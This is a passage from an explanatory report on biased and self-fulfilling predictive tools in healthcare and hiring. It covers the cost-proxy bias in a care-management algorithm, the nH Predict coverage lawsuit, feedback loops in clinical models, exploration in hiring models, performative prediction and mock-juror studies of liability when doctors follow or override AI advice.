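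The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs for the next year. Cost was a proxy label, a measurable outcome used in place of the one the hospital cares about. The choice seemed reasonable because sicker people have higher medical costs on average and the programme was partly meant to save money.

People generate costs only when they receive care. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get time off work or reach a clinic, and costs $10,000. A model that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the first patient higher, although they are equally ill.

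Black patients were more often in the second position. They cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Lack of insurance cannot explain this, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poverty, transport, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients as possible causes.

Comparing the accuracy of predictions across racial groups, a common check for bias, would not have revealed the problem. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease than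 White patients with the same score.

### How much the doctors corrected

The hospital's system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred patients above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who saw information from their records and decided whether they would benefit. The system did neither for patients below the 55th percentile, however ill they were.

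Even above the upper threshold, enrolment was not automatic in practice. Participants made up 1.3% of the sample, less than half the share above the 97th percentile, so doctors' choices and eligibility rules could have greatly affected who took part. To measure this effect, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the actual participants with those whom other selection rules would have chosen.

| Rule for choosing participants | Share who are Black |
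|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost in the whole sample | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions in the whole sample | 29.2% |

If doctors had chosen the sickest patients at each score level, the share of Black patients among those chosen would have been 8.6 percentage points higher than if they had chosen at random. The actual share was 0.9 points higher, about a tenth of that difference, and chance could easily have produced an increase that small. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the data are also compatible with no correction.

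The comparison assumes that the sickest patients should have come first, but a doctor may have preferred someone more likely to take part or benefit. Doctors' standards also differ. *Implementing a hybrid approach to select patients for care management* (2016) found that the share of patients whom clinicians identified as high-risk varied significantly between practices, possibly because their resources differed.

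A doctor would also have had difficulty noticing the bias, because she could see that her own patient was very ill but not that White patients elsewhere with the same score were healthier. The reviewers in the résumé experiment had the same difficulty noticing moderate bias.

### Changing the label

To correct this, Obermeyer and colleagues proposed predicting something closer to illness. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race. One predicted total cost, another the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model.

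Switching to the chronic-conditions model was a drawback for a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients. The highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs under that model, compared with 16.5% under the total-cost model.

The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The simulation never added White patients from below the threshold, although some were surely sicker than people above it. The 46.5% is therefore useful as a measure of how severe the bias was, but the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

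After the study, the researchers offered free help to remove bias from healthcare algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. It is unclear how many developers accepted, or how many programmes still use cost as the label.

### What nH Predict does

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The plans cover stays in skilled nursing facilities for patients who need daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, manages this care for UnitedHealth and other insurers.

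In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs say that nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay and discharge date by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. Length of stay can be a poor proxy too, because people may leave a nursing facility because they have recovered or because their insurer has stopped paying.

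UnitedHealth sets out its own account of the process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026):

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the prediction to plan the patient's discharge and to help set a date for reviewing coverage.
2. At the review, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
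3. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict, and decides whether coverage continues.

Coordinators can approve care but not deny it. UnitedHealth has also said publicly that only medical directors make coverage decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

Even if this account is accurate, the prediction can affect coverage by influencing when a case is reviewed. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same pace, but nH Predict estimates 12 days for one and 20 for the other. The first patient's coverage may be reviewed eight days earlier. A physician who ends her coverage at that review may never have seen the prediction, but without it he might not have reviewed her case that day. He can still approve more days, and the company says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment.

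### The alleged 1% target

The plaintiffs allege that the company limited this judgment by setting a target to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. They cite an investigation by the news outlet STAT.

For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, coordinators could hardly ever depart from the prediction. If it applied to a coordinator's average, they would have slightly more room. A coordinator with twenty patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, could exceed the 400-day total by four days. If one patient needed ten extra days, the others would have to leave a total of six days early for the coordinator to meet the target.

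Such a target would undermine the most useful protection in UnitedHealth's process, which is that a nurse who thinks a prediction is too short can approve more days without persuading a physician. If the allegation is true, she could lose her job for doing so.

A July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) gives the allegation some support. They wrote that the subcommittee's earlier inquiry had documented ways in which insurers' staff "may have been pressured" to follow machine-generated recommendations. They added that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth.

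The rise in denials is weaker evidence against nH Predict than it first appears. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023. If it had been the main cause of refused admissions, refusals should have fallen afterwards, but UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of these requests in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation. The company says it does not use nH Predict for either, so an insurer can evidently refuse a lot of care without the tool.

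### The lawsuit in 2026

The case began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth promises in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and physicians make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company broke this promise by using AI instead.

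The court can therefore rule without deciding whether any particular patient needed more care. UnitedHealth could win by showing that physicians really made the decisions, even if some of those decisions ended coverage too early. The plaintiffs have to show that a physician's approval was a formality, or that the company broke its promise in some other way.

The *Order* (2026) issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on 9 March may lead to evidence on this point. It requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on the tool's purpose and on whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It also requires records since November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth says it first used nH Predict for these plans in July 2019, so the plaintiffs can compare how it treated staff before and after.

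The company does not have to disclose the source code, but the plaintiffs could test for pressure without it. They would need the predicted and actual end of coverage for many stays. Older patients recover at very different speeds, so if coverage nearly always ended within hours of the prediction, accurate forecasting would be unlikely to explain the match.

The two sides also disagree about what members could recover. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the review process they were promised. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from challenging prices filed with a regulator.

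The plaintiffs still need permission to represent other members as a class. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to request it and set a date of about 6 December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Both dates may change, because at the September hearing she told the parties to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines.

### What appeal rates reveal about people who do not appeal

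The plaintiffs claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes social media posts still repeating the number in September 2026. The number is based on the plaintiffs' belief, for which they give no data, that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. Even if they are right, that is the reversal rate for denials that were appealed, which can be very different from the share of all denials that were wrong.

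Let *s* be the share of denials that people appeal, *r* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake, then

share of all denials that were wrong = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

The plaintiffs put *s*, the share of denials that are appealed, at 0.2%. Out of 100,000 denials, people would appeal 200 and win 180. The other 99,800 denials could all have been right or all wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% is also the wrong figure for these patients, because it comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

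The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) gives better figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The report covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 insurers, which had about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The reversal rate for appealed denials by naviHealth was 97%.

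Out of every 1,000 denials, then, people appealed 180 and won 171. What happened to the other 820 depends on *u*.

| Unappealed denials that were wrong (*u*) | Wrong denials that nobody corrected, per 1,000 denials | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 17.1% |
| 13% | 107 | 27.8% |
| 50% | 410 | 58.1% |
| 95% | 779 | 95.0% |

The 13% in the second row is from an earlier review by the same inspector general. It is the share of prior authorisation denials, across many kinds of care, that experts found to be wrong, according to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association. That is far below 95%, so treating the success rate of appeals as an error rate can be misleading. But the review was not specific to nursing facilities, so we can't use it to determine which row is right.

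People who appeal may have stronger cases. A hospital case worker is more likely to take the time to appeal when the records clearly support the patient. UnitedHealth refused to cover nursing care for one of the plaintiffs, Darlene Buckner, after her heart surgery. Her case worker appealed and won within a day. Some patients who did not appeal may have recovered well enough at home.

Others may have been too ill, confused or alone to appeal, and could need nursing care more than the people who did. If they make up a large part of the 820, the true *u* could be close to 95% or higher.

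The high success rate suggests that many unappealed denials were wrong. If people appealed whenever they had a reasonable chance, a fair number of appeals would fail, but almost none did. Another possible explanation is that insurers grant nearly every appeal because it supplies a missing document or because fighting it costs more than paying. In that case, some of the reversals did not correct a mistake, and even the 17.1% in the first row is too high.

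Success rates also vary between types of care. For inpatient rehabilitation, some ranged from 14% to 86%, according to the AHA, the hospitals' association. The 95% figure is therefore not a reliable guide to decisions that end a stay already under way, which the nH Predict lawsuit challenges along with refusals of admission. In the inspector general's data, insurers reversed their own or their contractors' decisions, whereas a patient whose coverage ends during a stay appeals to an independent review organisation. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients appeal these decisions and how many succeed.

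The plaintiffs' own experience suggests that appeals succeed less often than the claimed rate of more than 90%, although people who win their appeals have less reason to sue. Gene Lokken, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry all lost appeals to keep their nursing coverage. Lokken was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for a year until he died.

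Even a successful appeal may extend a patient's coverage only briefly. Glennette Kell could not walk after emergency surgery on her leg, and her doctor had referred her for about three months of nursing care. UnitedHealth ended her coverage after about two weeks, in September 2023. The independent reviewer restored it on 27 September, but the company had sent a second notice the day before. A third followed in October, and this time the reviewer sided with UnitedHealth. Kell paid about $10,000 herself. After another operation in November, she went home instead of to a nursing facility because she expected more denials, a decision that appeal statistics would not record.

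### Freedom to disagree and the information to do it well

The hospital's doctors were free to depart from the score, a freedom that UnitedHealth's coordinators allegedly lacked. The doctors needed either information about patients other than their own or a score that predicted illness. Training the score to predict illness would help without requiring each doctor to notice the bias, and it could also bring in patients whom the old score placed below the 55th percentile.

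If the alleged target exists, making nH Predict more accurate would not be enough. Suppose it predicts the median stay of similar past patients. Half of those patients stayed longer, so a coordinator would often need to depart from the prediction even if the model worked perfectly. Coordinators are in touch with patients and facilities and may know who needs more time. As with triage nurses, it would be fairer to judge them by patients' outcomes, such as falls and returns to hospital.

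The two groups of patients also differed in what they could find out. Patients whose nursing-home coverage ends receive a notice and can appeal, though the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth refuses to release the nH Predict report because it is proprietary. Patients whom the care programme passed over received no refusal that they could appeal, and probably never knew that a score existed. Researchers found the bias only because they obtained the scores and health records of nearly 50,000 people.

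## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

If nH Predict's estimates led UnitedHealth to end coverage sooner, patients would leave nursing homes sooner, and a model trained on those stays would predict even shorter ones. These predictions would be self-fulfilling, because they would lead to actions that make the predicted outcome more likely. Accuracy checks usually compare predictions with what happened afterwards, so they can miss the harm or even count it as a success.

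### A higher accuracy score and twenty more deaths

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has always treated everyone decides to spare some patients the side effects by treating only those predicted to live longest. The prediction model uses the tumour's growth rate, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats only the patients who don't benefit.

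A common measure of such a model is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots, for every threshold, the share of true cases the model correctly flags against the share of other cases it wrongly flags. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every survivor scored higher than every patient who died.

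Suppose a hospital treats two groups of 100 patients each. In group A, 30 patients survive, and in group B, 60 survive. A model correctly predicts survival rates of 30% and 60%. The hospital then withholds the treatment from anyone with a predicted survival rate below 50%, and only 10 patients in group A survive.

| | Everyone treated | Only group B treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 30 | 10 |
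| Survivors in group B | 60 | 60 |
| Deaths in both groups | 110 | 130 |
| Share of all survivors who were in group B | 60/90 = 66.7% | 60/70 = 85.7% |
| Share of all deaths that were in group A | 70/110 = 63.6% | 90/130 = 69.2% |
| AUC (average of the two shares) | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The model's predictions are the same in both columns. Its AUC rises because 20 more people in group A die, which makes the groups easier to tell apart.

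Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC can never fall in this kind of situation, provided the treatment does not reduce survival in either group and the rule reserves it for the group with the better prediction. The proof makes these assumptions:

- There are two groups of patients, one treatment and two possible outcomes.
- Before the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
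- Under the new rule, it treats one group and not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

If the hospital had previously treated no one, the same rule would give group B a treatment it lacked. The AUC would also rise, but this time because more people survived. A hospital therefore cannot use a higher AUC to determine whether the rule helped or harmed patients. High accuracy before deployment doesn't show this either, because the result holds for both accurate and inaccurate models.

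Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and real models use many characteristics, so the proof does not show how often this happens. But one counterexample shows that a good AUC does not guarantee that a model is safe. Yet US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues.

### What a calibration check can catch

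Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients it gives a 30% chance of survival, 30% survive. In the example, the model was calibrated at first, but after the new rule only 10% of group A survived.

Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed either group's outcomes. If a prediction of 30% was right for a group before deployment and is still right afterward, the group's survival rate has not changed. Either the group's treatment stayed the same, or it changed without affecting survival.

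They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which is a slight overstatement. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects. With more than two groups, a rule could also help some patients and harm others with the same score, and these changes could cancel out.

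A calibration check against the original predictions would expose the deaths in group A if somebody asked why survival had dropped. But a hospital might assume that its patients had become sicker and retrain the model on the new data. The model would then predict 10% for group A, and the check would no longer show a discrepancy.

### Withholding treatment from patients expected to die

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how retraining could make such a loop worse. In its hypothetical example, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. He doesn't get the machine and dies, as do others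 like him. In 2025 the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, and the model now predicts a 0% chance for such patients.

If ECMO improved, the hospital's records would not show that it could now save such patients. A family that challenged the decision would be told, correctly, that no recent patient like theirs had survived. The doctors' own experience would confirm this, so human review offers little protection.

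Overrides could provide the missing evidence by showing how patients fare when they get ECMO against the recommendation. But doctors would probably make exceptions for patients who seemed unusually strong, and those patients' survival would overstate the benefit for everyone else.

Doctors' own predictions can also change the outcomes they predict, without any software. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 people who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,431 died, and it was unclear whether they could have recovered. Most of the 1,431 died after doctors who expected severe brain damage withdrew life support. Small panels of experts reviewed each of these deaths. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had a 1% or greater chance of recovery with continued treatment.

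That criterion is generous, since one optimistic expert was enough to meet it. All the experts on the panel put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in only 15.9% of cases, and at least one put it at 10% or more in 14.2%. But the experts may have been too pessimistic, because they too had rarely seen what happens when treatment continues. Still, a model trained on these records would count all 1,431 deaths as evidence that such patients cannot recover.

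Some bad prognoses are probably right. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 German patients who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had a good outcome, and none of them had shown two or more unfavourable test results in the first two weeks. With only 33 good outcomes, the true share of such patients who would show two or more unfavourable results could still be as high as about 9%.

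Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, warn that AI could learn from deaths that resulted from earlier judgments that treatment was futile. They still think AI could, under certain conditions, help settle disputes about such treatment. They add that a patient may reasonably want a treatment with a very small chance of success if the alternative is certain death. By that reasoning, a 9% chance of survival with ECMO is a large gain for someone who would otherwise have none, and a rule based only on predicted survival does not account for this gain.

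### When a useful alert looks wrong

A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe an alert that warns when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent half the expected cases, so 20 patients develop low blood pressure instead of 40. The alert seems to overstate the risk by a factor of two.

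The AUC can mislead here as well. Suppose group A in the earlier example was originally untreated and had 10 survivors, and the model's warning then led the hospital to treat the group. The number of survivors would rise to 30, but the AUC would fall from 0.77 to 0.65. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it, even though the treatment it prompted had saved 20 people.

Retraining the sepsis alert could do similar damage. The new version would give the same patients a 20% risk, and if that is too low to trigger a warning, they would lose the treatment that had kept them safe. Doctors could also start ignoring an alert that often seems wrong, although their own response made it seem so.

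A drop in accuracy can also mean that a model works badly. To help tell the difference, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently doctors act on the model's advice. If they nearly always do, the drop may be a sign of success.

### Rejected applicants leave no results

The hospital could at least study what happened to the sepsis patients. An employer will probably find out if it has hired someone unsuitable, but not if it has rejected someone who would have excelled.

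As a result, employers correct estimates that are too high more readily than estimates that are too low. Suppose 30% of applicants with a music degree would get the job if a firm interviewed them. The firm has interviewed four and hired none, which would happen by chance 24% of the time. Its model therefore gives music graduates low scores, so the firm stops interviewing them and the estimate never changes. If the firm had happened to hire all four, it would have interviewed more music graduates and discovered that its estimate was too high.

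Some developers make up for missing data on applicants the firm did not interview by labelling them all unsuitable, which trains the model on recruiters' guesses as if they were facts.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a model that gives uncertain candidates a better chance. They used 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés and hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. A conventional model ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus:

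score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is greater for applicants who differ more from those in the training data. For example, an applicant with an estimated chance of 30% and an uncertainty of 2 points scores about 34. One with an estimated chance of 25% and an uncertainty of 10 points scores about 45 and gets the interview.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees |
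|---|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional model, but still 17 more than the recruiters. It also selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews, although nobody had instructed it to increase diversity. Both models used race and gender as inputs, which could be legally risky for an employer. Without these inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of the exploring model's interviewees fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share.

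The company did not use either model. Li and colleagues estimated how uninterviewed applicants would have done from the results of similar people who got an interview. These estimates would be too high if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data did not record. The researchers could check for this because the company assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the recruiters probably had not spotted such weaknesses.

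It is less clear whether the models found better workers. They predicted whom the company would hire, so they could reproduce its interviewers' prejudices. Fewer than 300 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had job performance ratings. The models could also learn only from applicants the recruiters had interviewed, which limited the main benefit of exploring. In a simulation in which Black applicants' chances of being hired rose over time, the exploring model detected the change sooner than the conventional one. When a group's chances fell, it selected fewer of that group's members for interviews, so exploration does not guarantee any group a lasting share of interviews.

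### Performative prediction

Performative prediction is the general theory of predictions that change the data later used to judge them. It includes cases where applicants alter their behaviour to suit a screening model. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy it describes. Perdomo and others brought the idea into machine learning in 2020.

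Standard machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model is in use. In performative prediction, using a model θ produces its own data, written D(θ), and the error that matters is

performative risk of θ = average error of θ on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces better. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data it would itself produce. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces give no reason to replace it.

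The retrained model in the two-group example is stable. It predicts survival rates of 10% and 60%, and the hospital treats only group B. The actual survival rates then match the predictions, so retraining the model again would change nothing.

Choosing the optimal model instead would not necessarily save group A. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. When the hospital treated everyone and the model predicted 30% and 60%, this error was 0.225. After the hospital stopped treating group A and retrained the model, the error fell to 0.165, so the retrained model scores better even though it led to 20 more deaths.

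Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error. Learning fits existing patterns better, and steering changes the world so that it becomes easier to predict. Here steering reduced the error, because deaths in group A became more predictable. A hospital could avoid rewarding this by judging the model on how many patients survive.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to find calibrated predictions, no matter how the predictions influence outcomes. This is consistent with the result by van Amsterdam and colleagues, because Perdomo requires calibration only on the data produced after deployment, and their retrained model meets that requirement too. Perdomo also shows that such predictions can be undesirable, and can even explain none of the differences in people's outcomes.

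### Finding out what would have happened

To detect these mistakes, a hospital or employer needs to know what would have happened if it had decided differently, and every way of finding out places a burden on someone.

A hospital group can introduce the model in randomly chosen units and compare patients' outcomes with those in the other units. In the two-group example, 90 of every 200 patients would survive in units without the rule and 70 in units with it. The ethical objection is that some patients get worse care because of where they were treated. But introducing a harmful rule everywhere would expose all patients to it and leave no comparison group, so when nobody knows whether a model helps, a trial is easier to justify than a full rollout. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. An average result could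 also hide harm to a small group, such as transplant patients.

Researchers can instead build a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. Suppose it predicts that treatment raises survival from 10% to 30% in group A and from 55% to 60% in group B. If treatment is scarce, group A should come first because it gains 20 percentage points rather than five, although its predicted survival is lower.

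Such a model needs data from trials, or records that include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave the treatment to patients who looked stronger in ways they did not record, the model will overstate the benefit. The ethical problem is that patients bear the risk if the model's assumptions are wrong, and nobody can fully check those assumptions. If no transplant patient has received ECMO for years, the model can only extrapolate from older records or from other patients.

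Employers can interview or hire some of the people they would normally reject, as the pymetrics researcher Sarah Bana recommends. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and published evaluations of their work, which substantially improved their later job prospects. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the whole market exceeded the cost of the experiment. But a single employer has little reason to pay for information that its competitors can use, so firms hire too few inexperienced people.

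One ethical problem with sampling is that some applicants with higher scores lose interviews to people chosen for what the employer might learn, and they will probably never know why. Someone hired as an experiment could also leave a secure job for one that does not suit them. An interview carries much less of this risk, but the employer learns less from it about how the person would perform.

In intensive care, sampling would mean giving ECMO to some patients whom the model expects to die. These patients could suffer complications, and another patient might need the machine. Such a study would need ethical approval and consent from the patient or family. The fairest way to start would be a lottery among patients just above and just below the threshold, because the model can barely distinguish a 9% chance of survival from an 11% chance.

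*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests considering both how strongly a model changes its surroundings and how serious the effects are. By that standard, a hospital should test an ECMO rule in a trial before adopting it, while an employer could set aside a few interviews for rejected applicants now.

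## Who is blamed when a doctor follows or overrides a tool

A doctor who suspects that a prediction is self-fulfilling can override it, but if the patient is then harmed, she may have to defend that choice in court. In experiments, people playing jurors blame a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. This gives doctors a reason to follow software they doubt. Few real malpractice cases have involved AI, so it is still largely unknown whether they work the same way.

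### Radiologists before mock jurors

In a NEJM AI study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 ordinary people to judge two fictional lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed lung cancer in a patient who died after delayed treatment. Participants read one of five versions, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One version had no AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives most of the results.

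| What jurors read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had found, the share of people siding with the patient was about 17 points higher than when no AI was used. When the AI had missed it too, the share was only 6 points lower than with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. A radiologist therefore risks more blame for overriding a flag but gets little protection from following an all-clear. One who wanted to avoid lawsuits would order a follow-up scan after every flag but would have no similar reason to trust an all-clear.

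Most follow-up scans ordered because an AI flagged a patient could be unnecessary. Suppose an AI catches 87% of abnormalities and correctly clears 89% of healthy people, which are typical figures for chest X-rays. If 20 of 1,000 patients have an abnormality, the AI flags about 125 people, and about 108 of them are healthy. A juror who hears only that the AI flagged the scan may think the radiologist ignored a warning that was almost certainly right. Bernstein says that once people knew the AI made mistakes, they had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it.

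Error rates can also mislead jurors in the radiologist's favour. In the same example, only about 3 of the AI's 875 all-clears are wrong, or 0.3%. That rate is low mainly because few patients have an abnormality, and the AI still misses 13% of abnormalities. On its own, the 0.3% figure makes a missed abnormality sound almost impossible to see, so a court would need both figures to judge how hard the case was.

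Blame also depends on how the radiologist uses the AI. In a follow-up experiment, 282 people judged a case in which the AI correctly flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist rejected the flag. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag, about the same as with no AI in the first study. It is unclear whether participants gave credit for the second reading or for a judgment made before seeing the AI's. Testing two readings after the flag could separate these explanations.

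### Chemotherapy doses and the AI's backing

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

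Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany. They also recruited German doctors, because German courts have no lay juries in these cases and usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
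|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard, accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard, rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, Americans' ratings of a doctor depended more on whether the doctor followed the AI's recommendation than on whether the dose was standard. Among doctors who gave the same dose, they rated a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended that dose than if it had recommended the other one, and this was true of both doses. Giving the standard dose instead of the non-standard one raised the rating by only 0.68 points.

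By 2023, Americans judged the doctor only 0.42 points more favorably when the AI had recommended the treatment. They may have become less impressed by AI, but the question was also worded slightly differently in the second survey. Among German doctors, the AI's recommendation made a clear difference only for the non-standard dose, which they judged 0.76 points more favorably when the AI had recommended it. Even people with medical training evidently excuse an unusual treatment more readily when software recommended it.

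Neither experiment included a doctor without an AI, so they cannot show whether using one raises or lowers the overall risk of being sued. They also start from the fact that the patient came to harm. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's risk depends on two things:

chance of losing a lawsuit = chance of harm × chance of blame if harm occurs

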